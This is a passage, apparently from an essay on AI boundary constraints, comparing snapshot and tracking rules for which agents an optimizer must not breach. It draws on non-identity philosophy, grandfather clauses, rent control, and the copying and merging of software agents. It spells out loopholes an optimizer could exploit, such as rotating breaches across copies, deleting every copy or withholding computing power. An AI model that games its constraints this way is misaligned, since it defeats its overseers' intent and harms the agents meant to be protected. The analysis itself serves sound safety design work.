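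Boonin objects that "better for the accident victims" can mean two things. It could mean that the victims suffer less harm from their accidents. That is a sensible aim, but it gives no reason to prefer a sighted child to a blind one, since being conceived does not harm the blind child. It could also mean that the victims end up healthier. On that reading, choosing the blind child would be wrong, but Tess could also succeed by steering accidents towards healthy people.

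Räsänen defends the second meaning with a case about contaminated water. An inspector can send the water to a rich district, where some residents' health falls from 100 to 90, or to a poor one, where some fall from 80 to 75. He thinks she should send it to the rich district, where it does more damage but leaves its victims healthier. The verdict is plausible, but it gives his principle little support, because concern for people who are already badly off explains it equally well and the residents of both districts exist whatever she does.

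Boonin also imagines a new doctor with twice as many applicants as places. If "my patients" should be as healthy as possible, the doctor should take the healthiest applicants, which is absurd. Räsänen replies that the doctor confers benefits, while procreation is more like the water case, where the aim is to prevent harm. He admits that curing disease also prevents harm, but his answer relies partly on the highly controversial claim that bringing someone into existence always harms them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit had a more basic doubt. He doubted that any familiar moral principle leads from "the couple's child is worse off" to the conclusion that the couple did wrong, when "the couple's child" refers to two different children.

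The tracking rule has less in common with Hare's account than the shared term "de dicto" suggests. Like Tess's duty, it is de dicto in scope because it covers whoever is there. But it doesn't compare one possible victim with another. If Tess were under a constraint never to injure anyone, steering an accident towards a healthy person would violate it just as much as steering it towards a sick one. The objections to de dicto *betterness* therefore don't refute the tracking rule.

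### Can there be a breach if nobody is worse off?

The non-identity argument is about whether an act makes people worse off, while a boundary constraint is about whether something has crossed their boundaries, which can happen without making them worse off.

James Woodward made this point about rights in reply to Parfit. In his example, as the encyclopedia reports it, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a plane ticket because of Smith's race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated his right against racial discrimination. Woodward holds that an act can likewise violate the rights of someone who would not have existed without it. *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (2015) also argues that people have claims against wrongful treatment that do not reduce to how well off they end up. Someone who violates your claims as a foreseeable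 side effect of his plans has discounted them, even if he did not intend the violation.

Parfit answered that people who are glad to be alive may not regret the act that led to their existence, and that someone with no regret has in effect waived the right. The encyclopedia compares this to the case of an unconscious patient who needs immediate heart surgery. The surgeon cuts him open without permission, but we assume his consent and nobody thinks the surgeon has wronged him.

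This answer is much weaker against the canister. The surgeon cannot repair the heart without cutting, so the patient must accept both. The canister's victims exist because burying it slightly changed who met whom, but the virus played no part in their existence. The optimizer could have buried an identical canister that never opens. The same people would have been born, because the two histories would not differ until the timer ran out, and nobody would have been infected. Compared with that option, the live canister makes each victim worse off in the ordinary sense, so they can object to the release even if they are glad of the burial.

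The same reply applies to the philosopher David Heyd's example of someone who buries glass in a wood before conceiving a child. If burying the glass affects when the child is conceived, the argument implies that it cannot make things worse for that child, though it might make things worse for a neighbour's child. But the parent could have buried something harmless in the same amount of time.

Non-identity does cause trouble for Davidad's test for a breach, which compares how well the model of an agent predicts with and without the act. Without the burial the victims would not exist, so there is nothing to compare, and under a literal reading of the test the burial is not a breach. A drafter can repair this by applying the test to the release instead of the burial, comparing the history in which the canister opens with one in which it stays shut. This repair works whenever the intrusion comes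 after the victim has begun to exist. Critch's measure of infiltration doesn't need it, because it uses only one history.

In the remaining cases, the supposed wrong lies in how an agent was made. Räsänen's main case is a woman who chooses an embryo that will become a blind child over one that will become a sighted child. Whether or not this choice is wrong, it crosses nobody's boundary. Depleting resources doesn't either, at least on Davidad's account, under which even destroying all of a person's food sources is almost surely not a breach. Someone who builds a software agent that wants whatever its maker wants may also never need to breach that agent's boundary. A tracking rule doesn't cover these cases, so it neither solves the non-identity problem nor depends on a solution.

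Critics also say that the rights-based reply implies that too many acts are wrong. Suppose an enslaved couple cannot escape, and any child they have will be born a slave. If creating someone whose rights will be violated is itself a violation, the couple does wrong by having a child, which is hard to believe. A boundary constraint avoids this if V(x) counts only breaches committed by the party that the rule binds. The slaveholder's breach of the child's boundary then does not count against the parents.

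### Claims that depend on being born

Herstein (2012) examines whether someone who does not yet exist can have a claim against anyone today under the two main theories of rights. The will theory holds that a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, and the interest theory holds that a right protects one of its holder's interests. He finds that under both theories, the non-identity argument seems to entail that future people have no rights.

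The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that the unborn have a claim only on the condition that they are later born. They have no interests yet, but an act done now can damage the interests they will have after birth. If they are never born, nobody has wronged them. In Feinberg's example, which Räsänen adapts, a man hides a bomb in a kindergarten with a timer set for six years. It kills or mutilates dozens of five-year-olds, none of whom had been born when he set it. Räsänen treats this as de dicto harm because nobody could say in advance which children would be there. But each injured child is also worse off than she would have been if the bomb had failed, so the harm is de re as well.

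Australian law follows a similar pattern for injuries before birth. According to Wellington (2010), a fetus has legal rights that "materialise when the child is born alive", and a person who injured it is then liable. The parallel is partial because a fetus already exists when the injury happens, whereas the children in Feinberg's example had not yet been conceived.

Written with the createdness flag, tracking has the same conditional form, since it covers x only *if* x exists at the time. It gives Dee no claim to be born, and protects her from the moment she is. It also matches a common view about procreation, which *The Person Affecting Restriction* calls Asymmetry: other things equal, we have reasons not to create people with bad lives but no reason to create people with good ones. Likewise, the tracking rule gives the optimizer a reason not to create someone it would go on to breach,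 and no reason to create anyone else. (An optimizer might exploit this by preventing births.)

### The case for a fixed list

Supporters of a snapshot can first argue that nobody is wronged by never existing. According to *Introduction*, an essay on utilitarianism and interests, there are no nonexistent individuals for whom never existing is worse or better. Philosophers disagree, however, about whether existing can be better for someone than not existing. Gustafsson and Kosonen list Bernard Williams, Parfit and John Broome among those who deny it, and Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz among those who affirm it. Reference is another problem. *Against Person-Affecting Views* (2009) doubts that there is any determinate possible person to refer to before anyone has been conceived. If so, a constraint about particular individuals could cover only those who already exist.

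These points show that the rule-maker doesn't owe anyone existence, but not that the optimizer may infect people who do come to exist. Tracking never requires the optimizer to create anyone, and it works without naming anyone in advance.

The better argument for a snapshot is that it is definite. Everyone can inspect the list when it is issued, and nobody can lengthen it later by declaring a new kind of machine an agent. A rule that covers all future agents may also bind people now alive in ways they cannot foresee, for the sake of beings whose nature they cannot foresee either. They might reasonably reject such a rule, in which case it would protect fewer agents than a narrower one they accepted.

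### The case for covering newcomers

Two neighbours might be born two days apart, one the day before the rule is issued and the other the day after. Forty years later they do the same work, and an attack would hurt either of them as much. Under the snapshot, the optimizer is allowed to break into the second neighbour's mind but not the first's. Nothing about the second neighbour seems to justify this. She is as much an agent as the first, and she had no control over when she was born.

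The snapshot permanently excludes anyone born after the date of issue, along with all their descendants. A defender may answer that every rule has to draw a line somewhere, and that lines such as a voting age are arbitrary too, but a child who is too young to vote will be old enough in a few years.

The argument from definiteness does not resolve this complaint either. A drafter who worries that people will dispute which machines are agents can narrow the description to "every living human" and still let it apply to whoever fits it at each moment. That would exclude some newcomers because of what they are, which needs its own defence, but it would not exclude anyone because of when they were born.

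## What happens when only those already present are protected?

Legislatures often protect only those already present. A city that starts requiring two exits in every restaurant may exempt the restaurants open on the day it passes the rule. This exemption, called a grandfather clause, works like a snapshot specification because the date fixes the list of exempt restaurants. A restaurant that opens a week later needs a second exit for as long as it operates.

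Vested rights, which are entitlements that a later change in the law does not take away, work in a similar way. In much of American land-use law, a builder who has a valid permit and has done substantial work under it may finish the building even if the council then rezones the land. The owner of the next plot, who has only drawings, has to follow the new rules.

Newcomers have less at stake in these cases than under a boundary constraint. A restaurant that misses the cutoff has to pay for a door, while a newcomer like Dee gets no protection from a snapshot. But governments have kept fixed lists for decades, and nobody has yet used one in a boundary constraint. The governments' experience shows what happens to the members of a list and how other people treat them.

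### Reasons for exempting those already present

The usual argument for a grandfather clause is reliance. The restaurateur spent her savings on a building with one exit because the law allowed it. Another argument is that it is unfair for a few owners to bear the cost of a reform that benefits the whole city. A third is practical, since people who stand to lose from a reform will fight it, and an exemption wins their consent.

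Rent control shows how strong the last motive can be. Asquith (2019), in *Rent Control*, observes that it shifts benefits from future tenants to present ones, who are numerous, well organized and aware of what they would lose if it were repealed. Future tenants may not live in the city yet, in which case they cannot vote there.

Shavell (2008) argues on economic grounds that past compliance reduces the benefit of changing a rule. Suppose a factory installed a decent smoke filter five years ago to meet the old standard. A better filter would cost the full price, but the public would gain only the difference between the two filters. At a new factory with no filter, the same money buys the whole improvement, so it may make sense to hold only the new factory to the higher standard. This argument doesn't justify exempting an old factory that never installed a filter.

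Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, rejects the argument from reliance as circular. People can reasonably expect an exemption for existing businesses if governments normally grant one, but not otherwise. Because these expectations depend on the policy, we can't use them to decide which policy to adopt. He makes a similar objection to the argument from fairness, because its proponents need a baseline for what counts as an unfair burden and often assume the one they are supposed to justify.

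Kaplow's own argument against relief compares the risk of a change in the law to the risk of a flood. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits in dry years and pass on the losses in wet ones. Similarly, suppose a workshop costs 100 to build and will earn 130, or nothing if the government finds its product harmful and bans it. If the chance of a ban is 30%, the expected earnings are 91, so the investor doesn't build. If she expects a grandfather clause, she will earn 130 either way, so she builds the workshop and her customers bear the harm. Partial relief has the same effect to a lesser degree.

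Kaplow would leave people who cannot afford the risk to private insurance, since an insurer can charge more for a riskier investment and so preserve the owner's incentives. He had already argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that the market seems a more efficient source of relief than the government. Sometimes he would also apply a reform retroactively. If a product was harmful all along, its makers should expect to pay for the harm they did before anyone discovered it.

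The argument relies on three assumptions that Kaplow states explicitly: the reforms are good, everyone knows in advance what relief to expect, and the form of relief does not affect which reforms the government adopts. If a reform is bad, relief that weakens its effects is an improvement. The argument from consent contradicts the last assumption, because a legislature that cannot exempt anyone may be unable to pass the reform.

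Kaplow also considers a reply from the legal scholar Fisch, who would protect people when a reform overturns law so long settled that a change seemed very unlikely. Kaplow answers that such laws are hard to identify and that no law changes instantly. By the time a reform passes, its chances have already risen enough that the old law no longer looks settled. He also doubts that reliance on such laws deserves protection.

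Much of this does not apply to a boundary constraint. Ann did not choose to be born before the date of issue, so the prospect of protection could not have influenced her birth, and nobody sells insurance that would restore her mind. But Kaplow's argument does apply to people who make agents. Someone who expects a list of protected programs to close on a known date has a reason to create as many as possible before then, much as developers rush to get permits before a rezoning. A drafter can prevent the rush by choosing a date that has already passed, but this is risky in another way because the drafter then knows exactly which agents were present on that date.

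### The date in the Oklahoma constitution

The term "grandfather clause" comes from American voting laws like the one the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *Guinn v. United States* (1915). Graber and Whittington, in *American Constitutionalism*, describe how Oklahoma's Democrats passed a constitutional amendment in July 1910 that required voters to pass a literacy test but exempted the descendants of anyone who had the right to vote on or before 1 January 1866.

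The exemption did not mention race, but its 1866 standard excluded black voters almost as completely as a list of names could have. Black men did not gain the vote in the former Confederate states until 1867, or nationwide until 1870, according to Ferrell History's *Guinn v. United States*. Graber and Whittington report that only 57 of the 55,684 African Americans in Oklahoma in 1900 met the standard, about one in a thousand.

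The Taft administration declined Republicans' request to act, but local federal attorneys arrested two election officials, Frank Guinn and J.J. Beal, for enforcing the grandfather clause. BlackPast's *Guinn v. United States (1915)* records that the government won convictions in 1911 and that the Supreme Court upheld them. The government's lawyers challenged only the grandfather clause and conceded that a racially neutral literacy test would be acceptable. The ruling was unanimous, and according to Ferrell History, the Court's reason was that the cut-off date was closely linked to the start of black voting.

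The descent rule mattered as much as the date. A man who was 21 at the start of 1866 was 65 in 1910, so exempting only the original voters would have covered only old men. Including their descendants kept the exemption useful to white voters of every age, but also passed the exclusion on to the children and grandchildren of people who had been slaves. Rules of descent can protect later generations of agents too, but *Guinn* shows that they preserve whatever selection the first list made.

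One reason to fix a boundary constraint's list of protected agents at the date of issue, rather than earlier, is that a drafter who backdates the list can compare several dates and pick the one that leaves out a particular group. Logic alone doesn't favor the date of issue, since any past date produces a fixed list. Using the date of issue makes deliberate exclusion harder but not impossible, because the drafter may still decide when to issue the rule, for example a week before a rival company switches on its software agents. A drafter could also exclude the same agents by accident.

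### The corner shop in a residential street

Zoning law has had to work out in detail what a place on a fixed list means. A nonconforming use is a use of land that was lawful when it began but that a later zoning rule forbids, such as a corner shop on a street the council has since reserved for houses. The council usually lets the shop stay, and then has to decide what counts as the same shop.

The table gives the common American answers, which vary by state and town, and the corresponding questions about Ann if she is on a snapshot list.

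| Event | Common rule for the shop | Question about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| The owner sells it | The buyer may carry on, because protection attaches to the use of the land and not to the owner | If Ann's mind moves to a machine, does her protection go with the mind or stay with the body? |
| The owner wants to expand | The council forbids it or allows a little | If implants make Ann far more capable, does the rule cover the implants? |
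| The shop stands empty | Protection ends after a set period, or once the owner clearly means to give it up | If nobody runs Ann's program for five years, is she still on the list? |
| A fire damages it | The owner may make repairs, but often may not rebuild after losing more than about half of the building's value | If engineers restore Ann from a stored file, is the restored agent Ann? |

The first row matters most because the answers to the others depend on it. If protection belonged to the shopkeeper, it would end when she retired and could follow her to another street. Since it belongs to the use, it can outlast any number of owners, but a buyer who turns the grocery into a nightclub may lose it. A drafter who writes "Ann" could likewise mean a living body, a pattern of memories and habits, or a legal person. These normally go together only because people have so far been unable to separate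 them.

Councils want nonconforming uses to disappear eventually, so they tend to settle doubtful cases against the owner. Some also set a deadline by which the use must stop. A drafter who wants to keep Ann safe should instead settle doubtful cases in her favour. If she is in a coma, for instance, a rule modelled on the empty shop would end her protection when she most needs it.

Protecting everything that Ann adds to herself is riskier, because she can then extend her protection to a house, a company or a network of computers simply by connecting them to her mind. The drafter therefore has to limit growth, and zoning offers only rough limits, such as the original plot or a fixed percentage of the original floor space.

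### The arithmetic of attrition

Even if everyone agrees on who is on the list, its members make up a shrinking share of the population. In the simplest case, this attrition follows an exact formula.

Let L be the number of listed agents still alive and P the size of the whole population. Suppose listed and unlisted agents die at the same yearly rate m, and newcomers arrive at a yearly rate b, as a proportion of the population. None of the newcomers is on the list.

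- L changes at the rate −m, because listed agents die and nobody joins them.
- P changes at the rate b − m, because newcomers arrive and agents die.
- The covered share, L/P, therefore changes at the rate −m − (b − m) = −b.

If everyone is covered at the start, the covered share after t years is

e^(−bt)

Deaths remove listed and unlisted agents in the same proportion, so only arrivals change the share of agents who are listed. At an arrival rate of b = 2% a year, that share halves in about 35 years (ln 2 / 0.02 ≈ 34.7) and falls to about 14% after a century.

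The number of survivors does depend on deaths. Suppose a list starts with 1,000 people, with m at 1% and b at 2%. After 35 years, about 705 of them are still alive and protected, but the population has grown to about 1,419, so about half of it is unprotected.

Longer lives therefore don't stop the covered share from falling. Even if no agent ever died, the share would fall just as fast. Only fewer arrivals would slow the decline. The same holds for an electorate that admits no new voters.

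The covered share can fall much faster when the agents are software, because software can be copied. If copying doubles the population every year, nobody dies, and the copies are not on the list, then after ten years there are 1,024 agents for every one at the start, and the list covers about 0.1% of them. After twenty years it covers about one in a million.

The equal death rate is unrealistic for humans over long periods, because the listed people grow old while many of the others are still young. With separate death rates m₁ for listed agents and m₂ for unlisted ones, and a covered share s, the share changes at the rate

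−b − (1 − s)(m₁ − m₂)

At first s is 1, so the second term is zero and the share falls at the rate b, whatever the two death rates are. Later, the share falls faster if those on the list have a higher death rate than the others. At b = 2%, the simple formula gives a covered share of 9% after 120 years, but by then nearly everyone on the list would be dead.

If unlisted agents die faster, perhaps because nothing forbids an optimizer from killing them, the covered share falls more slowly and can even rise. A high covered share can therefore result from deaths among unlisted agents.

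### Old power plants

Deaths and arrivals depend partly on the rule, because the people who deal with a fixed list can often influence how long its members last. American air pollution law gives some of these people a reason to make the members last longer.

The U.S. Clean Air Act's New Source Review, a permit programme dating from the 1970s, requires owners to get a permit before building a new major source of pollution or making a major modification to an existing one. The process often takes a year or more and includes an analysis of pollution controls, according to Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026). The owner of a plant that was already running needs no such permit if they leave it largely as it is.

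This can make an old plant worth keeping when it otherwise would not be. Suppose an old plant produces electricity at $40 per unit and a new one would produce it at $35. Pollution controls would add $12 at the old plant and $10 at the new one.

| Rule | Old plant | New plant | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | $40 | $35 | new |
| Controls on both | $52 | $45 | new |
| Controls on new plants only | $40 | $45 | old |

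The figures are invented, but they show how a rule meant to reduce pollution can keep the dirtier plant open. Only the rule that exempts existing plants has this effect. It also discourages owners from improving old plants, since a large enough improvement counts as a major modification and ends the exemption. Many American coal plants built before the programme ran for forty years or more. The exemption helped to prolong their use, although a plant that is already paid for is often cheap to run anyway.

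Existing owners may even prefer the reform to none. Kaplow notes that if a ban applies only to new manufacturers, the old ones gain protection from competition, so an exemption meant to spare them a loss can leave them with a profit. They then have a reason to keep newcomers off the list.

The basic rule still applied in 2026. In May, the Environmental Protection Agency's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* proposed letting developers build the parts of a project that emit no pollution before getting a permit. Data centers are among the projects that could benefit, and the requirements for polluting equipment would stay the same, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026). Comments were due by 29 June, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes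 Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026), and Bracewell (2026) still described the change as a proposal on 22 July.

### Tenants in San Francisco

An optimizer under a boundary constraint is more like a landlord with a protected tenant than the owner of an exempt old power plant, since the constraint prevents it from doing things that would raise its score. The landlord bears the cost of the tenant's protection and so may want it to end, whereas the plant's owner benefits from the exemption and wants it to last.

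San Francisco limits how fast a landlord can raise a sitting tenant's rent. When she leaves, he can charge the next tenant the market rent, which is called vacancy decontrol. The limit then applies to the new tenant, so the list of protected tenants isn't entirely fixed. But each tenant's low rent lasts only as long as she stays, and the longer she stays in a rising market, the more the landlord gains when she leaves. The city forbids evictions without a "just cause", such as unpaid rent or the owner's wish to move in. California's Ellis Act also allows a landlord to evict everyone in a building if he takes the whole building off the rental market.

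In November 1994, San Francisco voters narrowly ended the rent control exemption for small owner-occupied buildings built before 1980. *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019) compares people who were then renting in small buildings built in 1900–1979 with people renting in similar buildings built in 1980–1990, which stayed exempt. In the second group, an average of 54% were still at their old address in 1994–1999, 18% in 2000–2004 and 11% from 2005 on. Rent control made these shares 2.2, 3.5 and 1.5 percentage points higher in the first group. It helped some tenants stay, but most of the original group still left within a decade.

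Landlords responded too, by converting flats for sale or redeveloping the sites, and the number of renters living in the newly controlled buildings fell by 15 percentage points relative to 1994. Diamond and colleagues conclude that the smaller supply probably raised rents across the city, which in effect made future renters pay for the benefit to those who were there in 1994.

Landlords may also have evicted people in order to raise the rent. In *Rational Eviction* (2022), Geddes and Holz compared zip codes with many newly controlled flats to zip codes with few, before and after the vote. For every 1,000 newly controlled flats, they found about 12 additional eviction notices and 4.6 additional claims of wrongful eviction. In a zip code with an average number of these flats, notices rose by 82% and claims by 124%. The published version has larger counts, about 20 notices and 7.6 claims, but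 almost the same percentages, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *The Impact of Rent Control Expansion in San Francisco on Evictions* (2025).

The pattern of evictions fits this incentive. Evictions for unpaid rent and nuisance, which a landlord cannot directly control, stayed about level, while evictions in which the owner claimed to be moving in rose. A landlord who uses that ground honestly gains little, since he or a relative has to live in the flat for three years before he can reset the rent. But the city audited only about 10% of units a year, so a dishonest landlord had a fair chance of not being caught. The effects were also larger in poorer areas, where landlords might expect less resistance. One weakness is that only tenants in controlled flats can file wrongful eviction claims, so extending control could by itself raise the number of claims, though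 Geddes and Holz say this does not explain their results.

Brian Asquith found a different result in the same city. In *Do Rent Increases Reduce the Housing Supply Under Rent Control?* (2019), he studied the arrival of private commuter shuttles, which raised housing demand near their stops. Evictions should have risen near the new stops if landlords evict tenants to get higher rents, but landlords there became less likely to create vacancies through evictions and more likely to take flats off the rental market. In a companion paper, *Housing Supply Dynamics under Rent Control* (2019), Asquith found that when condominium prices rose by 5.4%, small landlords were 54% more likely to make a first application to convert.

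These results conflict less than they seem to. Geddes and Holz measured what happened when rent control reached new buildings, while Asquith measured how landlords already under rent control reacted to higher demand. Taking a flat off the market usually means evicting the tenant, so both studies found that landlords removed protected tenants. They differ mainly on whether the landlord then lets the flat to someone else.

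Gardner and Asquith (2025), in *The Effect of Rent Control Status on Eviction Filing Rates*, compared homes just on either side of the line between controlled and uncontrolled housing, using 13,887 eviction notices and nearly two million property tax records. They estimate that living in a controlled home raises a tenant's yearly chance of eviction by about 127%. The risk is still small, as the increase amounts to about three evictions a year per 1,000 homes. They blame later state laws that gave landlords both a financial reason to evict and a legal way to do it, rather than rent control in general.

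Blocking one legal way to remove tenants may not be enough to protect them. Asquith found that when the authorities made it harder to take buildings off the market, landlords evicted more tenants for alleged faults.

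## What do copying and merging do to each reading?

Anyone who protects software agents will have to work out what protection they owe when one agent becomes two or two become one, a problem a San Francisco landlord never faces with protected tenants. An engineer can copy a program exactly, and two programs may be able to merge.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are programs, all running on the date of issue. At step 1, an engineer saves Ann's complete state to a file, starts a second program from it, and keeps the file. Ann-1 continues on the old machine and Ann-2 runs on a new one. At the same step, Ben and Cal agree to merge into a single agent, Bel. The table shows whom each specification then protects.

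| | Snapshot | Tracking | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann-1 | yes, if running on the old machine makes her Ann | yes | yes |
| Ann-2 | undetermined: only if a copy continues Ann | yes | yes |
| The stored file | undetermined: only if a file continues Ann | undetermined: only if a file is an agent | undetermined: either condition would do |
| Bel | undetermined: only if she continues Ben or Cal | yes, as one agent | yes |
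| Ben and Cal | only through Bel, if she continues them | no | only through Bel |
| A copy of Dee, who arrived after the date of issue | no | yes | yes |

Even the first entry is less secure than it looks. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs* (2026), point out that a single conversation with a language model can move between many chips around the world. If the operator moves programs around like this, no program stays on "the old machine", so Ann-1 has no better claim to be Ann than Ann-2.

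The tracking and cumulative rules protect a running agent whatever her origin, so we can apply them without deciding which of the two is Ann. But they leave open whether Ann-1 and Ann-2 are two agents or one agent running twice.

### Breaching the copies in turn

If copies do count as Ann, the snapshot rule needs one of the two counterpart operators. Suppose it requires only that *some* counterpart of Ann be free of breaches at each step. The optimizer can then break into only Ann-1 at step 1, only Ann-2 at step 2, and keep alternating without ever violating the rule, because one of them is free of breaches at each step.

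With k Anns, it can breach k − 1 of them at every step. If it rotates which one it spares, each Ann spends (k − 1)/k of her time under attack, or 99% for a hundred Anns.

The trick works because the operator allows the counterpart to be chosen anew at every step. In ordinary temporal logic, "always φ" means "φ now, and from the next step, always φ". Gadducci and colleagues prove that laws of this kind fail once a thing can have several counterparts. They fail for the two Anns because some Ann is unharmed at step 1 and some Ann is unharmed at step 2, but no single Ann is unharmed at both. The laws hold again if each thing has at most one counterpart at the next step, so the failure comes from copying, not from deletion or merging.

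A drafter could write the unpacked version into the rule. The optimizer would then have to spare one unbroken line of copies throughout, but it could breach all the others continuously. If a stored file counts as a counterpart, the spared line might be the file, which would leave every running Ann open to attack.

Copies are also easier to attack than unrelated agents. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) notes that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weak points, then use the perfected attack on the whole "copy clan". So a breach of Ann-1 makes Ann-2 less safe, even though Ann-2 counts as the intact one under the rule.

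### Deleting all the copies

A rule requiring *every* counterpart of Ann to be free of breaches forbids this rotation, since any Ann under attack is a counterpart. But the optimizer can satisfy the rule by deleting Ann-1, Ann-2 and the file, because then no counterparts remain.

Adding a promise about the future does not ensure that the copies survive. Gadducci and colleagues define an every-counterpart version of "until", with which a drafter could write "nobody breaches any copy of Ann until all her copies have reached a safer machine". An optimizer can satisfy this without any copy arriving, by deleting them all on the way, because a condition on all remaining copies is trivially true when none remain.

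The drafter can define deletion as a breach. That prevents an optimizer from erasing a running program, but the optimizer can still stop paying for the computer the program runs on. Arbel and colleagues observe that an AI cannot run without computing power, but Davidad's test does not count ceasing to supply it as a breach, because that is only an omission. Unlike a human who loses one source of food, a program whose machine has stopped can't look for another machine.

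### What it costs to require both

The obvious repair is to demand that Ann always have at least one counterpart and that nothing ever breach any of her counterparts. In Gadducci and colleagues' notation, where present(x) means that x exists at the current step, this is

□present(Ann) ∧ (¬V(Ann) T false)

The first half uses the some-counterpart "always", and the second half uses the every-counterpart "always". This closes both gaps, because breaching the copies one after another violates the second half, and deleting them all or letting them all lapse violates the first.

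The drawback is that the rule now requires Ann to survive, which has the same consequences for natural death as any other use of the some-counterpart operator. It also gives the optimizer a reason to copy her, though she may not want to be three people. If a single copy has a 1% chance of accidental loss each year, and losses are independent, three copies have only a one-in-a-million chance of all disappearing in the same year. A constraint that forbids only infiltration would not protect her from being copied, because recording her state moves information outward, which Critch calls exfiltration.

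The combined rule also permits the optimizer to reduce a hundred Anns to one, if it does so by omission. To prevent that, the drafter could require that each copy, from the moment it exists, always have a counterpart of its own, but then no copy could ever end. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, a job that takes twenty minutes. Under the stricter rule, someone would have to keep all seventeen running forever.

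If the rule lets an agent end in approved ways, such as by her own choice, the drafter has to apply that exception to each copy separately. The natural wording, "Ann has a counterpart until she ends in an approved way", doesn't do this. With the some-counterpart "until", the first copy to choose to end satisfies the condition for Ann, and the rule no longer requires any other copy to survive. The drafter also has to say what counts as a copy's own choice when the optimizer controls the price of computing time.

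### Two agents become one

Even the combined test allows merging. When Ben and Cal merge into Bel, each has exactly one counterpart, and nobody breaches her, so both halves of the formula are true of Ben and of Cal even though two agents have become one. Ten agents could become one through nine mergers, each with the consent of both parties, and every listed agent would still have an intact counterpart at the end. The stricter rule that no copy may end doesn't prevent this either, and it would make merging the only way to get rid of surplus copies.

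Whether this is a loss depends on what the merger preserves. If Bel has all the memories and aims of both Ben and Cal, one could describe her as the two of them living on together. If she is Ben with a few of Cal's files attached, Cal has ended and Ben has grown. The counterpart relation is the same in both cases, because it records only that Bel continues Cal, not how much of him she keeps. An optimizer that benefits from having fewer boundaries in its way has a reason to recommend mergers, and it is allowed to do so through ordinary speech.

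Relations between the two agents may also disappear. In one of Gadducci and colleagues' examples, two nodes of a graph merge and an edge vanishes at the same step. If the edge stands for a debt that Ben owed Cal, the merged agent, Bel, has nobody to pay. Any rule that kept Cal out of Ben's memory no longer has two separate agents to apply to.

Before the merger, Ben and Cal each decide who may cross their own boundary. After they merge into Bel, it is less clear whose consent matters. If Ben had refused all edits to his memory and Cal had agreed to weekly edits from his maker, it is unclear whether Cal's maker may edit Bel.

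After the merger, both variables refer to Bel, so V(x) cannot be true for one and false for the other. This rules out the answer "it breaches Ben but not Cal".

- Bel's own present decision governs, and earlier permissions and refusals lapse. This suits a tracking rule, which sees one agent with one boundary.
- An edit needs the permission of both originals. This protects Ben's refusal, but neither of them can update it any more, so Bel may be unable to accept an edit she wants.
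- The permission of either original is enough. Anyone who wants access to Ben then needs only to merge him with someone more obliging.

The first seems best if Bel can decide freely, but that is doubtful if somebody designed the merger to make her agreeable. Bostrom and Shulman mention a safeguard that could help: earlier saved states of a digital mind approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. Ben and Cal could each leave a saved state to inspect Bel. But running the saved Ben means that a Ben exists again alongside her, and if he says no, the rule-maker has to decide whether undoing the merger would breach Bel's boundary.

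### Ninety copies and a fixed total

Protecting more agents from intrusion doesn't require protecting any of them less. If Ann makes ninety copies of herself, an optimizer can leave all of them alone without intruding on Ben any more than before. Votes and resources are different, because giving one agent a larger share leaves a smaller share for the others.

Consider ten agents who divide 1,000 units of computing time equally. Ann makes ninety copies of herself, and there are now a hundred agents.

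| How the total is divided | All 91 Anns together | Each Ann | Each of the nine others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copying | – | 100 | 100 |
| Equally among all agents who now exist | 910 | 10 | 10 |
| Equally among the original ten, with nothing for copies | 100 | 100 for the original, 0 for a copy | 100 |
| One share per original agent, which she divides with her copies | 100 | about 1.1 | 100 |

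Tracking gives the result in the second row, where the nine others lose 90% of what they had even though no one breached their boundaries. A snapshot gives the same result if it counts every copy as Ann and gives each a full share. Copying shifts votes in the same way. Ann needs only nine copies for a majority, since ten Anns can outvote nine others, and with ninety copies she has 91% of the vote.

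Ann's incentive to copy herself is strongest at the start. If there are n agents at first and she makes k copies, her family gets (1 + k)/(n + k) of the total. Her first copy raises the family's holding from 100 units to about 182, while the ninetieth adds less than one. A fee of 5 units per copy would stop her only after 32 copies, when her family holds nearly 79% of the total. To deter the first copy, the fee would have to exceed about 82 units, which is most of an agent's original share. If all ten agents make ninety copies each, every family is back at 100 units and has 91 members to support.

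Bostrom and Shulman write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. They also think a universal basic income would need limits on reproduction in the short run, and not only in the very long run as with humans. If each agent in the example were guaranteed 100 units instead of a share, Ann's copies would raise the total guaranteed from 1,000 units to 10,000.

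The two kinds of protection are not completely distinct. A running program occupies a computer, so if switching it off is a breach, every copy has a permanent claim on some hardware, which is in limited supply. Ann could also put a copy in each of ninety machine rooms that the optimizer wants to rebuild, blocking ninety projects instead of one. A drafter can limit this by protecting the program but not its location, so the operator may move it to another machine without a breach.

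A boundary constraint allows others to cross an agent's boundary if the agent consents, and copying can change the share of agents who consent. Suppose Ann is the only one of ten agents who accepts any edit her employer proposes. If she is copied ninety times, 91 of the 100 agents will accept. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" if there is market demand for such compliance. Each copy's consent might be genuine, but the employer would still have obtained a population that mostly accepts its edits without violating anyone's boundary.

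### False names

Economists faced a version of this problem when auctions moved online and one bidder could register several e-mail addresses. They call a mechanism false-name-proof if nobody gains by using more than one identity. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara studied combinatorial auctions, in which people bid for bundles of goods, and assumed that the auctioneer cannot tell which names belong to the same bidder.

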